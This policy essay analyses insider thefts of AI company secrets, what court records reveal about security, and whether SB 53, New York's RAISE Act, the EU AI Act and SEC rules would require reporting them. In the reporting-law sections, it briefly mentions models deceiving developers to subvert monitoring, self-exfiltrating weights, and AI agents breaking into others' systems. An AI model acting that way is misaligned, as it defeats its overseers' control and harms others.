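None of these cases includes an accusation that someone stole the weights of a frontier model. This is weak evidence that companies guard weights much better than design documents, because most of the accused were changing jobs or starting companies. An engineer who joins a competitor can use what he knows about training a model without anyone noticing, but he would have a much harder time explaining why he had brought a finished model from his last employer. Companies may still guard weights much better, since they have good reason to and weights are large enough that moving them should be easier to notice.

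A foreign intelligence service would have more use for the weights, and it might break in from outside instead of recruiting an employee. The victim might never learn whom to sue. A company whose weights were stolen would have unusually strong reasons to keep quiet, because the news could alarm customers, investors and governments. The lack of a weight-theft case is therefore only slight evidence that nobody has stolen any.

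### Which thefts reach a court

A theft appears in the table only if the company noticed it, worked out who did it, and decided that a lawsuit or a call to the FBI was worth the trouble. Some thefts are left out at each step, and the public can't see how many.

Li's case nearly didn't become public. In *X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Xuechen Li* (2025), xAI says it held off suing because Li appeared to be cooperating. On 18 August he had signed an authorisation that would have let the company search his accounts and delete its files, but he said he couldn't remember a password. If he had supplied the right one, xAI might have recovered the material privately. The public would then know much less about xAI's monitoring, and nobody outside would know that the record of the transfer had gone unnoticed for 17 days.

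In the 2014 US State of Cybercrime Survey, which CERT helped to run, organisations said they dealt with about three quarters of insider incidents internally, without taking legal action or involving the police. The survey is old, and it counted fraud and sabotage as well as theft of secrets, so the figure may be quite wrong for AI companies today. Still, if the true share is at all similar, the table covers a small, unusual minority of the thefts that companies know about.

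Insider-threat research can't fully correct for this, because CERT built much of its case collection from court records. The finding about the last 30 days may have the same problem. Companies look hardest at what people did just before they left, so they will find the most theft in that period whether or not most of it happens then.

The detection lags are biased in a less obvious way. The comparison includes only thefts that have come to light, which leaves out recent thefts that take a long time to detect. If another xAI engineer had copied files on the same day as Li, and the company took as long to notice as Google did with Ding, the theft would not come to light until March 2027. Detection will therefore look faster in the cases from 2025 and 2026 than in those from 2015 or 2022, even if companies have not improved.

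Even within a case, the evidence is skewed towards conduct that was easy to find. Apple says it has "virtually no visibility" into events at OpenAI, and it drew many of its examples from messages that people had left on Apple laptops. Liu allegedly told Peng to switch to another messaging app so that Apple wouldn't notice. Anyone who had used a private phone from the start would be much less likely to appear in Apple's complaint.

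### What each side gains by its description

As a defendant, OpenAI criticises how Apple handled its files, but as a counterclaimant it has to defend its own security. Apple has to praise its own security while finding fault with OpenAI's. Both companies' general descriptions of security are therefore weak evidence, as is xAI's phrase "industry leading".

Prosecutors also have an interest in making the victim look careful. In the superseding indictment, they put the events of December 2023 under the heading "Google Detects DING's Exfiltration of Google Confidential Information". Google did detect the upload of 2 December, but it found the much larger loss, covered in the same passage, only after it learned of Ding's pitch in Beijing. The prosecutors said that automated tools and human analysts regularly assessed Google's badge and login data, but didn't explain why this had not exposed the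 false badge scans.

Officials' comments to the press warrant more caution than the indictment does. After the verdict, an FBI assistant director called it the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). Less than seven months later, Judge Chhabria threw out all the espionage convictions.

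Plaintiffs may also present lawful behaviour as part of a theft. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford Law School professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if they took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. Readers interested in security can therefore concentrate on the files and logs rather than the number of people who changed jobs.

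Defendants' denials can also be hard to interpret. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reports that Li has denied wrongdoing, despite the handwritten admission that xAI describes. He may be disputing only that the files were trade secrets or that he meant any harm.

### The case for using these records

Court papers are still among the best available checks on what companies say about their security. A company can call its monitoring "robust" on its website at little risk, but a witness who knowingly lies under oath about a material fact can go to prison, and a judge can penalise lawyers who file claims without a reasonable basis. These threats are weaker than they sound, since prosecutions for lying in civil cases are rare and a phrase like "industry leading" is too vague to count as perjury. But they should make people careful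 about specific facts, such as the date of a transfer, especially when the other side can ask for the log.

Questioning by the other side matters more than the threat of punishment. Waymo's "stringent" protections looked much weaker after Uber's lawyer questioned the engineer who designed the lidar server. The allegation that OpenAI's product plans were presented to Apple executives may face a similar test. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI sues Apple over data theft for new device* reports that Apple denies the presentation took place. Lawyers can question the executives who were supposedly there and ask for their calendars and slides, which outsiders can't do to check a company's blog post.

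Admissions against a company's interest are the most useful part of the record. Apple disclosed that a former employee could still open its engineering files, and OpenAI disclosed that it had failed to detect the removal of more than a hundred files. The Federal Rules of Evidence sometimes allow an unavailable witness's out-of-court statement for a similar reason. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if it was true.

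But these admissions also helped the companies that made them. Apple had to explain how Liu got in, and a "rare, previously unknown" bug sounds better than careless account management. OpenAI wanted to accuse Apple. The admissions are therefore better evidence that the failures occurred than of why they occurred.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that even accurate court records address a narrower question than how secure a company is. The law requires only reasonable measures to protect secrets, and paperwork can go a long way towards meeting that standard. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling et al., 2010) found that confidentiality agreements with employees and business partners were the most important measures when courts decided whether an owner had done enough. If judges still think this way, a company with well-drafted contracts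 could win its case even if nobody checks its logs.

The descriptions are also old by the time the public sees them. Ding's jury heard in January 2026 about software that had missed uploads in 2022 and 2023, and Google had no reason to say at trial whether it had since closed that gap. Apple says it fixed the login bug quickly after finding it, so the weakness was gone before the public heard of it. The delay was unusually short in Li's case, where the complaint came 34 days after the alleged copying.

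Sealing removes much of the technical detail an expert would want, such as which transfers the software flags and how long the company keeps its logs. Even the public description of what someone took can be too general to judge. The News International's *OpenAI vs. Apple* reports OpenAI's complaint that Apple has named broad categories of hardware but no specific secrets. Apple may well have good reasons not to publish a precise list, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether what Liu allegedly took deserved much stronger protection.

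Despite these objections, court cases can refute a claim about security, though they can't confirm one. If a company says that its software prevents exfiltration, one well-documented upload to a private account shows that the software doesn't always do so, however unusual the case. But even a hundred cases wouldn't show that a control works, because the attempts it stops seldom lead to a lawsuit.

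For the same reason, the records can't show which companies have better security. Google appears three times in the table and Anthropic doesn't appear at all, but Google is also far larger, keeps extensive logs and has referred engineers to the authorities. A company with no cases might have excellent security, be bad at noticing theft, or prefer to settle.

### Publicity and the decision to call the police

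If outsiders use court records to criticise victims, companies may become less willing to report thefts or sue. Victims already have to worry that a trial will expose the secret, and their share price may also fall. Chris Carr and Larry Gorman argued in *The Revictimization of Companies by the Stock Market Who Report Trade Secret Theft Under the Economic Espionage Act* (2001) that share prices tended to fall when such thefts became public. They had few cases to study because the law was then five years old, and the falls might partly reflect the loss of the secret. But even if the effect is small, fear of it could deter a company from coming forward.

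Going to the police may worry a company more than suing, because the company gives up control of the case. xAI chose when to sue Li and what to put in its complaint, and it can drop the case if discovery becomes uncomfortable. After Google went to the FBI about Ding, prosecutors decided what to charge and which Google employees to call as witnesses. Google couldn't have ended the trial to spare its investigator from questions about why he closed the case.

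Google still went to the authorities over both Ding and Samaneh Ghandali, so the deterrent does not always work. A very large company can survive some embarrassment, and it may want to show other employees that stealing has consequences. The deterrent is probably stronger for a company like Scale AI, whose customers trust it with their plans and could leave.

Critics can avoid discouraging disclosure by considering how a theft came to light. A company that finds a theft in its own logs and sues within weeks has done better than one that finds it and says nothing, even though only the first will get bad press. If people treat xAI's 17 days as a scandal, the next company has one more reason to settle quietly with its engineer, and the public won't learn how long its logs went unread.

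## Whether reporting duties would have disclosed the same thefts

A company that settles quietly with an engineer avoids a public complaint, but it may still have to report the theft to a government. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents, and US securities rules require listed companies to announce serious cybersecurity incidents. If these duties covered thefts like Ding's, the public could learn about them without a lawsuit.

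Reporting duties mostly would not have disclosed the same thefts. Google could reasonably have decided it had no duty to report Ding's uploads, and OpenAI had no evident duty to report the device files it accuses Employee X of taking. xAI might have had to tell European officials about Li, but the public would not have seen the report.

### What each rule covers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires "frontier developers" to report "critical safety incidents". A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds of incident. Only one is about theft. It covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or exfiltration, if this "results in death or bodily injury".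 The others are harm from a catastrophic risk, a model that kills or injures someone after its developer loses control of it, and a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

Under this definition, a developer would therefore not have to report the theft of its model's weights until somebody got hurt, even if the model were the best in the world. That might happen years later, and the developer might never find out that its model was used in an attack.

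New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists the same four kinds of incident in nearly the same words. The original bill was broader. According to the New York State Senate's text, it counted "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release" of model weights as a safety incident even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also counted critical failures of a developer's technical or administrative controls. The governor signed the act in December 2025 but negotiated a replacement, which lawmakers introduced the following month, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

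Law firms have mostly presented the replacement as a way to bring New York closer to California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists three main changes, which concern which companies count as large developers, the size of the penalties and the start date. The narrower definition of an incident matters more than any of these for the reporting of stolen weights.

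The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that has directly or indirectly led to one of several harms, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property.

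Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute provides as *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to report within five days "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The glossary's definition of (self-)exfiltration also covers a model's "associated assets", which it doesn't define. Of the AI-specific rules, only this one might cover a theft of code, or a theft of weights that has hurt nobody.

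The US securities rule, Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, is not specific to AI. It requires listed companies to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the systems or the information on them. That information can include chip designs, source code and model weights.

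| Rule | Who must report | What a reportable theft can involve | Must harm follow? | Deadline | Who receives the report | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Model weights | Yes, death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | No; anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
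| RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Model weights | Yes, death or injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No; anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |
| AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Model weights and undefined "associated assets" | Yes under the Act; arguably not under the Code | 5 days for a serious breach | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |
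| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies | Any information on the company's systems | No, but the incident must be material | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The SEC | Yes |

### The three leaks under the four rules

The table assumes that all four rules applied to every case. Some did apply at the time. The SEC's rule took effect for large companies on 18 December 2023, eleven days before Google found the bulk of Ding's uploads. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, nine days before xAI's log review. Both those duties and SB 53 were in force when OpenAI found Employee X's transfers in 2026.

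| Rule | Ding, Google | Li, xAI (alleged) | Employee X, OpenAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| AI Act and Code | No | Close call | Almost certainly not |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Close call, probably not material | xAI was private; if listed, probably yes | OpenAI was private; if listed, a close call |

**Ding and the securities rule.** Ding had permission to read many of the documents but not to upload them to a personal account. The upload looks like an unauthorized occurrence, and when the SEC proposed the rule, its examples included someone who exceeded authorized access and stole intellectual property. It is less clear whether the theft was material to Alphabet, Google's parent, which had revenue of more than $300 billion in 2023. Investors might well have cared that designs for Google's AI chips were in the account of a man who was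 raising money in Beijing. But Google still had the designs, and it had no evidence that anyone else had received them. Alphabet could reasonably have decided that the theft was not material, and it doesn't appear to have filed a notice.

A prompt public notice might also have helped Ding by warning him, even if it didn't name him. If Alphabet had decided on Friday 29 December that the theft was material, it would have had to announce it by 5 January, the day Google referred the case to the FBI. That was one day before agents searched Ding's home and two days before his flight to Beijing. The US attorney general can delay a notice that would threaten national security or public safety, but the Justice Department would have had to decide within days. A confidential report to a regulator would have avoided this problem.

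Google's largest model at the end of 2023 was Gemini Ultra, which outside estimates say took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. That is above the European threshold but below the American ones. Even if Ding had taken Gemini's weights and somebody had been hurt as a result, California would have encouraged but not required Google to report the incident, because the state's reporting duty covers only models above its threshold.

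The best argument for reporting Li's case under the European rules is that xAI's training code is an "associated asset" of its Grok model. Li had permission to work with the code but not to send it to his own storage, so he could count as an "unauthorised actor" for that transfer. The Code's signatories also agree to interpret it with the aim of reducing systemic risk, and xAI had signed the security chapter.

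The best argument against a duty to report these thefts is that the AI Act's definitions prevail over the Code's when the two conflict. An engineer's copying of files is not obviously an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and nobody has alleged that the copying led to any of the harms on the Act's list. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also deals first with the duty to report incidents and then mentions model theft in connection with the duty to secure a model. The Code's five-day deadline starts when a company learns that its *model* was involved in the breach, which fits stolen weights better than stolen code.

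I think this reading is somewhat stronger for code.

The Code's wording on weights is explicit and would be hard to dispute, so xAI would have had to report the theft if Li had taken the weights too. Official guidance on borderline cases is scarce. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems and leaves out developers of general-purpose models.

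If xAI owed a report, it was due on 16 August 2025, twelve days before the company sued. No outsider would know whether xAI sent one.

If xAI had been a listed company, it would probably have had to tell investors as well. If Li took its entire source code, xAI could hardly have called the loss immaterial, because its main assets are its models and the code behind them.

**Employee X and the device files.** The files OpenAI describes are about hardware, so neither SB 53 nor the Code's wording on weights covers them. OpenAI could comply with both without reporting anything to a regulator. If OpenAI had been listed, the securities rule would have been harder to apply, because investors might care a great deal about the company's first device. OpenAI might also have said that it didn't yet know enough to decide. It was still asking for time to investigate when it told the court about the files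 in October 2026, as Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in damage to property, which can be intangible, as trade secrets are. xAI might value Grok's code at more than that. But the damage must come from a frontier model's actions, such as doing, without meaningful human supervision, what would be theft if a person did it. A theft of trade secrets worth more than $1 billion could therefore trigger a report if an AI agent committed it, but not if an engineer did. A company also couldn't count a fall in its share price toward the threshold. New York's act excludes lost equity value, and a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the same exclusion.

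### What the companies publish about insiders

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. It must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", so they have to address insiders. But the requirement doesn't cover training code or chip designs, and developers may redact details to protect their security or trade secrets. A framework can therefore satisfy the law without mentioning any of the controls that Ding or Li got past.

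xAI's framework of 20 August 2025 contained a strong claim. The company said its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. It had discovered Li's alleged copying nine days earlier. Li was a non-state actor, and on xAI's own account he was motivated enough to rename the files and delete his logs. The claim could still be true if "critical model information" meant only the weights, but readers had no way to know that xAI was at that moment trying to get its files back from a former engineer.

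Google's September 2025 framework was more modest. It measured Google's protection of model weights against five security levels from the research organisation RAND, which associates the third level with stopping insiders and organised cybercriminals. For several dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks, Google recommended only the second level, so it did not promise that an employee would be unable to take those models' weights. The framework is also about weights, so it would not have shown how Google protected the chip documents that Ding copied.

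OpenAI mentioned insiders in its system card for GPT-5, a safety report it published with the model in August 2025. It listed access controls, limits on data leaving its systems, monitoring and an insider-risk programme, and said it took steps to protect sensitive intellectual property as well as weights. If its allegation against Employee X is true, more than 100 files about an unreleased product went to personal accounts less than a year later, and no one stopped them (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device*). OpenAI may have had far tighter controls around its weights, but the system card is too general to show how much tighter, or whether the insider-risk programme covered the hardware group.

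Anthropic has not appeared in any of the court cases, but it published the clearest exclusion of some insiders. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, the security standard for its most capable models did not cover "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request more access to them. The standard also excluded insiders working under the influence of a foreign state. An engineer with access as wide as Li's could easily have been in the excluded group.

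That admission is more useful than xAI's blanket assurance because it shows which thefts the company did not claim it could stop. But it is hard to reconcile with the EU's Code, which requires signatories to set a security goal that covers insider threats. The Code's examples of insiders include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A developer could argue that the goal may vary with how dangerous its models are, but it couldn't leave insiders out.

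Court records could help enforce these claims. Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company's framework promised daily reviews of its logs, and its own security manager testified that nobody had read them for a month, the state's attorney general could use that testimony to start an investigation. Morrison Foerster gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies of this size, so the embarrassment might matter more.

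### Agents get reports, employees get lawsuits

OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed reports in 2026 on incidents caused by their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with limited supervision. Neither company appears to have published anything comparable about a theft by an employee. OpenAI's account of Employee X became public only because the company was already in court with Apple.

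There are some decent reasons for the difference. A company can publish an agent's logs without invading anyone's privacy or risking a defamation suit. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may announce it first. When an employee is the suspect, the FBI may want the company to keep quiet, and its lawyers will worry that openly describing weak controls could undermine the company's later claim that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

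A company such as OpenAI or Google could still publish anonymous annual statistics on how many employees it had caught sending confidential files to personal accounts, what kinds of files they sent, and how long the transfers had gone unnoticed. These figures would be much less sensitive than an employee's name and would show whether cases like Ding's are rare.

The laws also treat models and people differently. Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt, provided that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. No equivalent duty covers an engineer who disguises files and deletes logs. The Code's definition of insider threats includes both people and models, but its reporting deadlines depend on a model's involvement in the incident.

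### What reports could add

A good reporting system could still give regulators information that no court case will provide. It could also alert them sooner. Ding's theft became public 67 days after Google discovered it, and the Ghandali case became public about 30 months after Google's discovery. Under the Code, the first report of stolen weights is due within five days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the later requirements as updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root-cause analysis, which prosecutors and plaintiffs often have little reason to provide.

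These deadlines would not have helped Google find Ding's first uploads any sooner, though, because they all start when the company discovers the incident, learns enough to suspect it, or decides that it matters.

Reports could also cover near misses. If Larkfield's software blocks an engineer's attempt to upload model weights, the company has lost nothing and little reason exists to sue, but the attempt is good evidence of whether its controls work. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but didn't. Signatories must update their safety reports to the AI Office if near misses seriously undermine their case that a model's risks are acceptable. They must also include relevant patterns of near misses when they report a serious incident. They don't have to report every blocked upload, so the AI Office may see only the worst ones.

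The protection of weights is probably where confidential reporting can add most, because none of the court cases concerns stolen weights. Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it normally has to give the AI Office a report that describes all its security measures, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Among the measures the Code expects are:

- a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights;
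- an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage;
- a review, at least every six months, of who and what can access the weights;
- background checks on people who could get access, and periodic tests of employees' integrity.

Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose. The alert is particularly relevant to the copying that xAI alleges against Li and Fraiture. If xAI had such alerts for its weights but not for its code, the AI Office could learn that from xAI's report, but a reader of the lawsuits could not. The public gets at most a summary, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its security.

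A reporting duty doesn't depend on whether a company wants to sue, so it would also apply to a theft that ended in a private settlement or arbitration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California also accepts reports from the public, which could help when an outsider knows about a theft before the company does. An outsider told Google about Ding's pitch in Beijing, for example.

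But the definition is so narrow that the yearly summaries may contain almost nothing about theft. If California reports no incidents involving stolen weights in 2027, that could mean that nobody stole any, that companies failed to notice, or that thefts occurred but had not yet led to a death. A report of no incidents would have been more informative under New York's original definition, because developers would have had to report some thefts before anyone got hurt.

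### Questions and audits

Regulators can also ask for information without waiting for an incident. In 2026, the European Commission sent requests for information on security. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that give incorrect or misleading answers. This resembles discovery but doesn't require a lawsuit, and the Commission can ask about weights as easily as about source code. However, the Commission lacks a competitor's lawyers, who in the Waymo case knew the technology and had a strong incentive to find the weak points. The answers are confidential, so they help the public only if the Commission publishes findings or forces a company to fix something.

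The official form for reporting incidents is less flexible. The European Commission issued a template in November 2025 whose fields follow the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company does not have to complete the template if it decides that an employee's theft is not a serious incident.

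Illinois will go further and require audits from 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't require them.

An auditor can check controls when nothing has gone wrong, whereas lawsuits and incident reports normally come only after something has. At Larkfield, an auditor could pick ten engineers who left in the past year and ask who reviewed their file transfers, when, and what the reviewer did about anything unusual. If nobody had reviewed the transfers of seven of them, Larkfield would have a serious problem even if all seven had taken nothing.

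How much an audit reveals depends on its scope. The audits in California's draft would have tested whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. If Larkfield's protocol covers only model weights, an auditor could find no violations while its engineers email training code to their private accounts. The auditor would also need to examine the controls on code, chip designs and departing staff, and the public would need to see at least a summary of the findings.
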